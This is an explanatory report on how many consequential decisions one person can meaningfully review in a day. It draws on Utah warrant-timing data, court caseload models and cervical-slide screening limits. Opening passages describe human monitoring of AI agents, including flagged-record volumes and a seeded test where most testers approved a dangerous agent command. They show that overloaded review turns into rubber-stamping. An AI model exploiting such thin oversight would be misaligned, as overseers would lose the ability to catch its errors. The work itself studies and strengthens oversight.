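# How Many Consequential Decisions a Person Can Meaningfully Review in a Day

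## What counts as a meaningful review, and the basic calculation

Many organisations that hand work to AI systems still require a named person to approve some decisions before they take effect, such as a contract the software drafted, a supplier it chose or a change it prepared for a live computer system. Judges, doctors and bank officers worked under similar rules long before AI, but software can submit proposals far faster than the people who used to write them, while the number of approvers grows slowly. Someone therefore has to work out how many decisions one approver can take in a day before the approval becomes a formality.

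A *consequential decision* is one where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. A *reserved approval* is a decision that may take effect only after a named human has approved it. A decision can be one without being the other, since an organisation can require approval for trivial expense claims but not for grave decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gives examples from AI development that are both: approving a costly training run, releasing a model, and weakening the oversight of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Senior staff and safety committees still make those decisions.

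About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reading flagged records is monitoring rather than approval, but approvals face the same pressure. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers with too much AI output to check must either approve it without proper review or delegate the reviewing to more agents. Slow approval also delays work. Anthropic reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

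### What makes a review meaningful

A *meaningful review* is one by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to notice a bad decision and stop it. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a decision without an examination that could have led to refusal. A reviewer can therefore rubber-stamp a good decision, for example by approving it in ten seconds when a fault would have taken longer to find.

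Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the idea into four conditions, each of which a person overseeing an AI system must meet:

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that nobody will act on, gives only the appearance of a choice.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
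- Self-control: the person can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger motive pulling the other way.

On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an approver who had no time to learn the facts is a poor person to blame when a bad decision gets through. Time pressure reduces epistemic access first, and exhaustion reduces both epistemic access and self-control. A heavy enough daily load can therefore prevent meaningful review even when the reviewer has full authority and the best of motives. Sterz and colleagues don't list skill as a condition because they treat competence as something that makes the four conditions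 easier to meet.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the same four conditions a year later in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or symbolic gesture, and effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Organisations must therefore give reviewers enough time for the question they are answering. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence.

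In one of the EDPS's cases, reviewers' authority failed in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined the help they got. Advisers had the formal power to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Whether a review is "meaningful" also matters legally. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the draft, special rules apply to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and "solely automated" means without meaningful human involvement. A signature at the end of the process would not be enough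 to avoid the rules.

The four conditions do not yield a number. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come closer to a measure by judging oversight on how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They count available time among the organisational factors that determine whether it can. The four conditions help explain why a review failed, but nobody can directly observe a reviewer's epistemic access, so a daily limit has to rest on something countable, such as the share of bad decisions that reviewers stop.

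### Pace, quota, cap and capacity

"How many a day?" can refer to four different numbers, and people often quote one as if it were another. The *observed pace* is how many decisions reviewers actually complete in a day, whatever the quality. A *quota* is how many an employer expects them to complete. A *cap* is the most a rule allows them to complete or be assigned. *Capacity* is the most a reviewer can complete while quality stays above a stated floor.

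Suppose reviewers in an office complete 90 approvals a day, their manager expects 80, and company policy forbids more than 120. If a test showed that they start missing too many bad decisions beyond 40 a day, their capacity would be 40. They could stay within the policy limit and still miss too many bad decisions.

Quotas can do harm directly. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritized volume over accuracy. The staff had the power and understanding to override the system, so of the four conditions, the one missing was the right intentions, because of the targets they were given.

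*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case. Psychologists and computer scientists in workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

Caps are rarer than quotas, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. Making the limit depend on risk is sensible, because a single limit for all approvals would be too strict for the routine ones or too loose for the rest.

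### Why a high approval rate proves little

The share of requests that reviewers approve is the easiest statistic to collect, but a share close to 100% does not prove rubber-stamping. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for intelligence warrants in secret, received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and denied eleven. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Clarke argues that this 99.97% approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully the court reviews requests. Applications take time and put reputations at risk, and government lawyers who have filed thousands of them know what the judges will accept, so they have no reason to file one that would lose. Judges approved a similar share of ordinary criminal wiretap requests, 99.93% of 50,419 between 1968 and 2012.

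The court's procedure also keeps some refusals out of its approval rate. A judge first reads a draft application, and court staff tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can then add information, amend the request or drop it. The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), in the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, told the US Senate that the published rate counts only final applications. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton added that what counts as substantive can be a judgement call.

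This argument shows that a high approval rate need not mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show that their review is meaningful. Clarke concedes that hearings with only one side present may all be rubber stamps to some degree. The argument about selection also works only where the submitter loses something when a request is refused. An AI agent that can draft another request in seconds loses almost nothing, so an organisation cannot assume that its agents submit only sound requests unless something filters them first. A high approval rate is best treated as a reason to look further. The EDPS treats it that way when it reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, whose recommendations police officers followed in 95% of cases.

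### The basic calculation

Capacity comes from a division:

decisions per day = usable review minutes ÷ required minutes per decision

The denominator is the *required time*, the minutes a competent reviewer needs to examine one decision well enough to meet the quality floor. A floor might require, for instance, that reviewers stop at least 80% of bad decisions and wrongly stop no more than 5% of good ones. Without a floor, the result would be arbitrary, because clicking "approve" every two seconds would count as review.

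If breaks, meetings and messages leave a reviewer five hours (300 minutes) in a working day, that is enough time to review 100 decisions at 3 minutes each or 10 at 30 minutes each. This is why arguments about daily limits are usually about how long each review needs to take.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same relation as a constraint on a whole institution: V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Naito describes the constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but its logic is hard to dispute, and it shows how little hiring helps against steady growth. If the load rises by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones the overflow by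 only 2.6 years. Growth on that scale is plausible, since researchers who adopted language models increased their output of preprints (papers posted before formal review) by between 24% and 89%.

The formula needs the average required time, which can be much longer than the time a typical case takes. If nine decisions in ten take 3 minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is 8.7 minutes, and 300 minutes cover about 34 decisions instead of 100. Leaving out refusals can cause a similar error. In Naito's breakdown, the work on an item includes both the judgement and the response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. Where refusing takes longer than approving, an estimate based on approvals will understate the required time, and a reviewer who is behind schedule has a reason to approve.

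The division simplifies several things. The required time has to be measured, as it can be for judges who review search warrants, and it changes with what the reviewer sees. A summary with a machine's recommendation is quicker to read than a full file, but it encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The formula also assumes that reviewers work as well in the last minute of the day as in the first, and that work is always waiting for them. Real requests arrive in bursts, so a reviewer whose *utilisation* (the share of available review time that arriving work fills) is near 100% will soon have a backlog.

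### Hits, misses and false alarms

A quality floor needs units. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to pick out the cases that matter from the many that do not. Three rates describe it. The *base rate* is the share of submitted decisions that are in fact bad. The *hit rate* is the share of those bad decisions that the reviewer catches. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly stops. For 1,000 decisions with a base rate of 2%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the outcomes are:

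| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decision | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Good decision | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correct approvals) | 980 |

This reviewer approves 935 of the 1,000, or 93.5%. A second reviewer who reads nothing and stops 65 decisions at random has the same approval rate and can expect to catch one bad decision out of 20.

The number of caught errors is not enough to show whether review is working either. Naito calculates the errors an institution observes as V × p × d and the errors it misses as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of decisions, p is the base rate of errors and d is the hit rate. Suppose the 1,000 decisions become 2,000 and the hurried reviewer's hit rate falls from 80% to 40%. At the same 2% base rate, there are now 40 bad decisions. The reviewer still catches 16 but misses 24 instead of 4.

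Because misses go unnoticed until the harm appears, measuring a hit rate usually takes a *seeded case*, a test case with a known answer placed among real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports both an approval rate and a hit rate for a coding agent that asks its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% could reflect careful reading. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it, a hit rate of 13.6%.

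Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. They were also answering prompts that developers can see dozens or hundreds of times a day, so the figure is weak evidence about an approver who spends half an hour on each decision.

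## How many minutes one decision needs

Daily capacity is the usable minutes in a day divided by the minutes one decision needs, so if the estimate of minutes per decision is half what it should be, the apparent capacity doubles. An organisation can make this estimate by timing its reviewers at work, or by working out what a proper review involves from the length of the file or the judgement of experienced people. The two methods can produce very different estimates, because busy reviewers may work faster than they would recommend.

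Judges who review search warrants provide the best evidence of the difference. Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval before they search a home or demand someone's phone records. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The judge's approval is a reserved approval of a consequential decision, since nobody can undo the search of a home. The person whose home or records would be searched usually doesn't know about the request, so nobody argues the other side.

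### What the clock showed in Utah

Officers in Utah apply for warrants through an electronic system that records, to the second, when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used those records to time the review of 33,465 applications handled by about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds. Judges decided 3,684 applications, or 11%, within a minute. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

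These times are upper limits on review time because they cover everything from opening the file to the decision, including any interruptions and, for approvals, issuing the warrant.

The median refusal took 6 minutes 54 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds for the median approval. In principle a refusal could be quicker, because a judge can stop reading once a required element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges must also give a reason when they refuse.

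Warrant review was already fast before the electronic system. In 84 warrant proceedings observed for a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds.

Some of the quickest reviews in Utah are hard to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking, based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant whose affidavit listed "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises to search. The judge apparently let the system copy the officer's entries into the warrant, which did not identify whose phone it was. When de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants, they judged most of them justified but found several with very thin grounds. Judges therefore missed some bad applications, but we can't calculate what share of bad applications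 they caught, because Utah had not kept the text of those they refused.

### Three minutes or twelve

Utah's judiciary disputed the study in a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It objected to the method and to inaccuracies in the data, which the courts had pointed out almost a year before publication but did not specify in the statement. The courts' own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

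Much of the gap between three minutes and twelve probably comes from comparing a median with a mean, since a few very long reviews can pull the mean far above the median. The longest recorded review in Utah lasted 126 days, presumably because someone forgot about it. The mean is 22 minutes 45 seconds with every record included, but it fell to 9 minutes 3 seconds after de Figueiredo and colleagues removed 17 reviews longer than 60 hours. The judiciary's 12 minutes lies between those figures and is compatible with a three-minute median. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had already reported the same pattern in a year of Utah approvals, where the average was about eight minutes even though judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

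In five usable hours, a judge could review 98 warrants at the median time, 33 at the study's adjusted mean, or 25 at the judiciary's figure. Calculating a daily limit requires the mean, although the mean is a poor measure of the attention a typical warrant gets. The mean is probably also too high here, because even the adjusted figure includes time when judges left files open while doing something else.

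The number of warrants alone does not explain the speed. Utah's busiest judicial district, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day. A single on-call judge who reviewed all of them at nine minutes each would have spent about two hours and twenty minutes. However, the on-call judge typically also rules on arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, and some requests arrive at night.

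### Whether longer files got more time

If judges read every affidavit through, longer ones should take more time. In the raw data, de Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation between an approved affidavit's word count and its review time (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.066 when they counted only the words that set out the facts of the case. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

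The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how closely the points cluster around a line, and forgotten files scatter the points widely. Some approvals in the data took more than 40 hours for reasons unrelated to the affidavit's length.

By contrast, in a regression that held constant the judge's background, the district, the date and the type of warrant, each additional word was associated with about a tenth of a second more review time, or one minute for every 600 words. So judges did spend longer on longer affidavits, but they spent far less time on the extra text than ordinary reading would take.

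In the same regression, reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served, and judges who had once been criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than the others. De Figueiredo and colleagues caution that these are associations. Senior judges may be quicker because they have learned what to look for, because they look less carefully than they used to, or because they can choose shifts with simpler warrants.

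Most judges had a median review time between two and four minutes, but a few had a median of about one minute. In the most extreme districts, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Judges who receive a similar mix of applications should need roughly similar amounts of time, so either the slowest were wasting time or the fastest were skipping something.

### The missing baseline

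None of these figures establishes how long a decision needs. De Figueiredo and colleagues say they do not know how long a judge should spend on a given warrant, or what share of applications deserved approval. In a podcast interview, Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), de Figueiredo recalled that the judges they interviewed were divided on whether three minutes was enough for the median warrant.

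The legal scholar Maximo Langer, reviewing the study for Jotwell, found its concerns persuasive even without a baseline. One argument he picks out is that most judges refuse at least 4% or 5% of applications, so a judge who approves virtually everything is probably letting some bad ones through. Several officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they sometimes hold an application until a more favourable judge comes on shift, which would send lenient judges weaker applications, not the stronger ones that could justify their higher approval rates.

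Experience does little to correct the pace of review. As the researchers explained on Proof Over Precedent, the judge who approves a warrant usually doesn't hear the later prosecution, and so may never learn that a court threw out the evidence. Many approvers in other organisations are in the same position. Without knowing how often they were wrong, they may misjudge how much time they need.

### A floor from reading speed

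Without a baseline, it is still possible to calculate a time below which nobody could have read the file:

minimum reading time = number of words ÷ reading speed

De Figueiredo and colleagues use an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for adults reading English nonfiction, from an analysis that pooled 190 studies. At that speed, a review of 3 minutes 3 seconds covers about 726 words. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take just over four minutes. About a quarter of approved affidavits had roughly 1,500 words or more, and 1,500 words take 6.3 minutes to read. The 2,700-word affidavit that a judge approved in 46 seconds would have taken more than 11 minutes.

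Reading speed also limits how much a person can review in a day. A reviewer with 300 usable minutes can read about 71,400 words at this speed. That is 47 documents of 1,500 words, or seven contracts of 10,000 words, with no time left to check a fact, ask a question or think. Code, spreadsheets and images need separate measurements.

A judge who reviews warrants regularly can probably read them faster than 238 words a minute. Law students read court opinions considerably faster than lay readers do, and people generally read faster when they know the kind of document. A regular reviewer also knows where the important passages are and has seen the rest many times. Each affidavit includes 188 words of standard text from the form, plus what officers call the "hero statement", which describes the officer's training and experience. The facts of the case make up only about half of a typical affidavit,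 with a median of 465 words. A judge who went straight to the facts could read them in about two minutes at the ordinary 238 words a minute and have a minute left to decide.

De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several versions of this objection:

- Applications to draw blood from suspected drunk drivers are short and nearly identical. Leaving them out raised the median time for an approval by only 21 seconds.
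- Judges might go quickly through an application they have already sent back once. Counting only first submissions raised the overall median by two seconds.
- Judges might save time on near-copies of other affidavits. Removing those lowered the median for approvals by about 12 seconds.

They also compared the time taken for each approval with reading speeds of up to 650 words a minute, about as fast as people can scan a text for particular words. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit even at that speed, and some were too quick for the judge to have read just the facts. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

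The faster people read, the less they understand, even when they are only looking for the main ideas. Comprehension drops most for technical information and small details, and the fault in an approval is often a small detail, such as a wrong address or a search that covers one person too many. Skipping the routine parts is also risky. A judge who read only the facts would have missed the iPhone, which appeared in the entry for the premises.

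A minimum reading time can show that a review was too short, but not that it was long enough, because someone can spend ten minutes on a file without understanding it. It is most useful for spotting impossible workloads. If an approver's queue contains 200,000 words a day, the organisation can tell without a study that most of it will go unread.

### How courts count a judge's minutes

Courts face a similar problem when they have to show how many judges they need. Many US courts use a *weighted-caseload study*, which gives each type of case a weight in minutes. Counting cases alone doesn't work, because a murder trial takes far longer than a traffic offence. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises US courts, has a guide to the method with a separate procedure for judges.

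Judges first keep a log of their time for some weeks, noting how many minutes they spend on each type of case. The analysts divide those minutes by the number of cases of that type to get its weight. They then multiply each weight by the number of such cases that arrive in a year, add up the results, and divide by the minutes one judge has available:

judges needed = total of (cases of each type × minutes per case) ÷ minutes available per judge

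Suppose the logs show 30 minutes for a small claim and 300 for a serious criminal case. A court that receives 2,000 small claims and 200 serious criminal cases a year has 120,000 minutes of work, half of it from the criminal cases. If a judge has 80,000 minutes a year for casework, the court needs one and a half judges.

Estimating the available minutes also takes care. The Montana Judicial Branch's *Judicial Officer Need Model*, which uses the state's 2025 filings, starts from 101,760 minutes per judge per year, or 212 eight-hour days. It then subtracts a fixed 12,920 minutes and a travel allowance that varies by district. This leaves judges in the Thirteenth District with 87,380 minutes a year, or about 6.9 hours a day. Judges in the Twenty-second, where travel takes 23,093 minutes a year, have about 5.2 hours a day. Two judges with the same skill and the same kinds of case would therefore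 have quite different capacities.

Montana's filings required 5,277,536 minutes of work, enough for 62.4 judges, but the state had 56.75. The Montana Legislature's *District Court Judicial Officer Model* (2024) had already found a shortfall using the 2023 filings, when the state needed 63.1 judges and had 54.75.

When a court has too few judges, they either work longer hours or give each case less time. KUER (2026) reported that Utah district judges' caseloads averaged 109% and that some were around 130%. If 100% represents a full load and a judge at 130% works normal hours, each case gets about 77% of the time allotted to it. Kasey Wright, a Utah judge who resigned in July 2026 after less than two years, wrote that judges were working 50 to 60 hours a week and that many had well over a thousand cases, according to KSL's *Judge resigns, says workload for Utah courts is 'not sustainable'*.

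A weight is the average time a judge spends on all the work in a case, including cases that end early, so it doesn't measure how long a single decision takes. An organisation can still apply the method to approvals by having reviewers log their minutes for each type of request. The log should include time spent on questions, corrections and refusals, which a record of clicks on "approve" would leave out.

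### Logs record haste

The main weakness of using a time log to set workloads is that the method is circular. If a type of case needs 30 minutes but overworked judges have been giving it 20, the formula will use the logged 20 minutes, and the court will appear to have enough judges as long as they keep rushing. If the workload then grows and they cut the time to 15 minutes, the next study will show that each judge can handle even more cases. A company would have the same problem if it timed its approvers during a busy quarter and turned the result into a quota.

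Logs also go out of date when the work changes. Nancy Sylvester, a former lawyer for the Utah courts, told KSL that people representing themselves now use AI to generate long court filings full of errors. A weight set before that change would be too low for a judge who has to read these filings. People who approve AI-written proposals could have the same problem if a new model produces proposals three times as long.

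Court studies try to correct for haste. The *Judicial Workload Report 2024* (2024) treats the weights from its time data as preliminary, then makes a "quality adjustment" in two parts. One is a survey on whether there is enough time to do the work properly. The other uses expert groups and the Delphi method, in which members give estimates, see the others' answers, and revise their own, often over several rounds. A group might decide, for example, that judges need five more minutes to explain a ruling to someone without a lawyer, and raise that weight.

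### Asking experts what a proper review requires

The whole estimate can come from experts. The National Public Defense Workload Study, published in 2023, used panels of experts to set the hours a lawyer needs for each type of criminal case when the client is too poor to pay for a lawyer. The result therefore did not depend on how little time overloaded lawyers were giving their clients.

Expert estimates avoid the circularity of time logs, but they can be too high. Someone asked how long a careful professional should take may describe an ideal, with every document read and every doubt followed up. The organisation pays for the hours the panel estimates, so panel members have no financial reason to keep the figure low. They may even have an interest in raising it, since a higher figure supports a case for more staff and lighter workloads. But experts who have spent their careers in overloaded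 offices may treat a rushed pace as normal and set the figure too low.

A panel's estimate is easier to check if it gives a time for each step instead of only a total. For a payment to a new supplier, the panel might allow two minutes to confirm the bank details, four to compare the invoice with the contract, and three to read the justification, for a total of nine. Someone who thinks nine minutes is too long then has to say which step to drop or shorten, and the organisation can ask what kind of error that change would let through.

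If the logs show 5 minutes per decision and the panel estimates 25, a reviewer with 300 usable minutes can review either 60 decisions a day or 12. Averaging the two estimates would have no particular justification. The logged times may be short because the reviewers were efficient experts or because they were careless, and the panel may have included unnecessary steps. Neither method measures what share of bad decisions reviewers catch, so the only way to choose is to test how that share changes with the time allowed.

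### Separate times for separate classes

A single required time works badly when decisions differ in difficulty. Utah's warrants show how much they can differ, even within one kind of approval. The table uses figures from de Figueiredo and colleagues for warrants that judges approved. The means exclude extreme outliers, and a warrant involving two types of crime counts under both.

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Reading time at 238 words a minute | Median review | Mean review |
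|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 663 | 2:47 | 1:59 | 2:49 |
| Drugs | 1,161 | 4:53 | 3:12 | 6:53 |
| Property | 1,198 | 5:02 | 3:35 | 8:42 |
| Violence | 1,255 | 5:16 | 3:35 | 8:51 |
| Vice and morals | 1,392 | 5:51 | 3:51 | 10:07 |

In all five classes, the median review was shorter than the time needed to read the median affidavit at ordinary speed, but judges spent more time per affidavit in the classes with longer affidavits. The median length divided by the median time was between 334 and 363 words a minute in every class. That range is surprisingly narrow, given how little the length of an individual affidavit predicted its review time.

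The median vice warrant took about twice as long as the median motor vehicle warrant, but the mean time was 3.6 times as high because some vice warrants took very long.

When decisions are grouped into classes by the time they require, the daily limit applies to minutes instead of decisions. The total time required across all classes must not exceed the reviewer's usable minutes. Suppose routine approvals need 3 minutes each, standard ones 12 and complex ones 45. A reviewer with 300 minutes could take 30 routine, 10 standard and 2 complex approvals in a day. One more complex approval would mean 15 fewer routine ones. A limit of 42 decisions a day would fit that mix exactly, but it would also allow 42 complex approvals, which need more than 31 hours.

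Review times still vary within a class. A quarter of the vice warrants took 2 minutes 8 seconds or less, and another quarter took more than seven and a half minutes. Requests also have to be classified before anyone examines them, usually by type, length or the amount of money involved, so a request that looks routine can turn out to be difficult. Reviewers therefore need a way to move a request into a class that allows more time when they find something odd. Without one, a reviewer who stops to investigate falls behind, and the easiest way to catch up is to approve the next few requests unread.

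## What is lost when reviewers go faster

To measure how many bad decisions get through at a given pace, the same people have to work at different speeds while someone counts what they miss. Few professions have tried this. The most useful case comes from laboratories that screen cervical slides for signs of cancer. US law caps the number of slides one person may examine in a day, and in 2010 an Indiana laboratory published what happened when three of its screeners sped up.

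### The task and its legal limit

A Pap test puts cells from the cervix, typically between 5,000 and 100,000 of them, on a glass slide. A screener, or cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. Abnormal slides go to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. The screener can report the others as negative without a doctor seeing them, and laboratories recheck only about a tenth of the negatives. Reporting a slide as negative is a lot like approving a request, because both are usually correct, quicker than the alternative, and rarely checked again.

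In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on several women harmed by tests that wrongly came back negative. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) puts the workload in some of the laboratories involved at about 200 slides a day or more. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes the pathologist Ann Moriarty on laboratories of that period that paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, whose regulations limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours.

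The limit of 100 slides in an eight-hour day allows 4.8 minutes for each. It falls in proportion to the hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may examine no more than 50.

No study supported the number 100. Birdsong says there was no robust data but that the country clearly needed a limit. In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the number to expert consensus.

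The regulation, as Roberson (2012) quotes it, calls 100 "an absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as anyone's performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories seem to have skipped much of this individual assessment. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. He had also never seen a laboratory notice on its own that someone had exceeded the limit.

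Most screeners worked well below the cap of 100 slides a day. *How Many Slides* (Thompson and Mason, 2004) surveyed 244 of them and found an average of 55.4 slides a day and a median of 60. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) still proposes raising the state's stricter limit for cervical slides from 80 to 100.

### Three screeners speed up

By the time of the Indiana study, software had changed the job. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and picks out the 22 small areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at those 22 and can report the slide as negative if they all look normal. Otherwise, the screener has to search the whole slide, which is called a full manual review.

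Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, studied how fast people could work with this system before they became less accurate. Three screeners, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, screened 9,667 slides over eight weeks with no other duties. Other screeners in the laboratory then rescreened every slide.

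The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks. For the next three, they worked as fast as they felt they could without lowering the quality of their work. In the last two weeks, each had a personal target about 15% above that pace. Elsheikh and colleagues told them the target was an expectation, not a quota, and gave no advice on how to reach it.

| | Usual pace | As fast as felt safe | Target about 15% higher |
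|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per slide | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Screener 1: slides a day | 79 | 87 | 110 |
| Screener 1: share found abnormal | 10.4% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Screener 2: slides a day | 87 | 100 | 118 |
| Screener 2: share found abnormal | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Screener 3: slides a day | 98 | 121 | 128 |
| Screener 3: share found abnormal | 11.7% | 8.2% | 8.5% |

From the first phase to the last, the average pace rose from 88 slides a day to 118, and the share of slides that got a full manual review fell from 25.2% to 20.1%. The share of slides that screeners found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Screeners reviewed 30 more slides a day but found less than one more abnormal slide a day. At the original rate, they would have found about three more.

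The second phase may be the most useful for setting a limit, because two of the three screeners were already finding fewer abnormal slides at a speed they considered safe. Asking reviewers how fast they can safely go is therefore probably unreliable.

The 8.3% is uncertain because the published counts do not match it. One table lists 300 abnormal findings among 3,107 slides in the last phase, which is 9.7%. The three screeners' totals add up to 267, or 8.6%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% would be hard to explain by chance (p is about .02), but a fall to 9.7% could easily be chance.

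The count of missed cases is more direct evidence. The second look found 11 abnormal slides that the screeners had called negative in the first phase and 21 in the last phase. Misses rose from 3.8% to 7.0% of the abnormal findings. The p-value was .08, so a difference at least this large would occur about 8 times in 100 if speed had no effect.

The second look also missed things. Earlier research had put its hit rate at only 30%, so the true number of misses was probably about three times the number it found. On that assumption, the screeners' own hit rate falls from about 90% to between 81% and 83%. Elsheikh and colleagues also reran their significance test with the tripled numbers and got a p-value below .01. That test isn't sound, because the added misses were estimated, not observed, and multiplying the counts makes any difference look more certain.

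### What the screeners stopped doing

Four days after the study ended, Elsheikh and colleagues interviewed the screeners about how they had gone faster. The screeners had stopped glancing outside the edges of the 22 fields, as they normally would. They began to treat mild cell changes as normal, when previously they would have done a full manual review. They stopped checking for infections and for a type of cell that should be present in a good sample. They no longer showed difficult slides to colleagues, because it took too long. Two screeners used a timer to keep pace.

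The screeners set their own quota and kept to it, although nobody had given them one. They said they had come to see their main task as getting through as many slides as possible, and that they felt guilty for thinking less about the patients. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the yeast they had noticed was on the current slide or on one from two slides earlier. All three thought they could not routinely work at the later speeds.

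Most of these shortcuts would not show up in a record of completed work, because each slide still had a result and a named reviewer. An exception is the drop in full manual reviews, and an organisation can watch for similar drops in its own approvals. If reviewers open fewer attachments or ask fewer questions as their pace rises, they are probably cutting the steps that catch subtle faults.

The losses were concentrated in subtle cases. Screeners kept finding low-grade lesions, which are fairly easy to recognise, at almost the same rate (1.9% of slides, then 1.8%). Findings in the vaguest category, atypical cells that may or may not matter, fell from 6.7% to 4.9%. High-grade lesions, the serious precursors of cancer, fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, but with 24 cases in each phase that difference means little.

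Some of the lost findings may have been false alarms. The laboratory tested the atypical cases for the high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which cause nearly all cervical cancer, and the share that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hurried screeners were letting milder abnormalities pass. But HPV-positive atypical cases made up about the same share of all slides in the first phase (89 of 2,795, or 3.2%) as in the last (102 of 3,107, or 3.3%). Nearly all of the drop was in atypical cases without the virus, which are less likely to be dangerous. The evidence that speed did harm is therefore mainly the ten extra misses.

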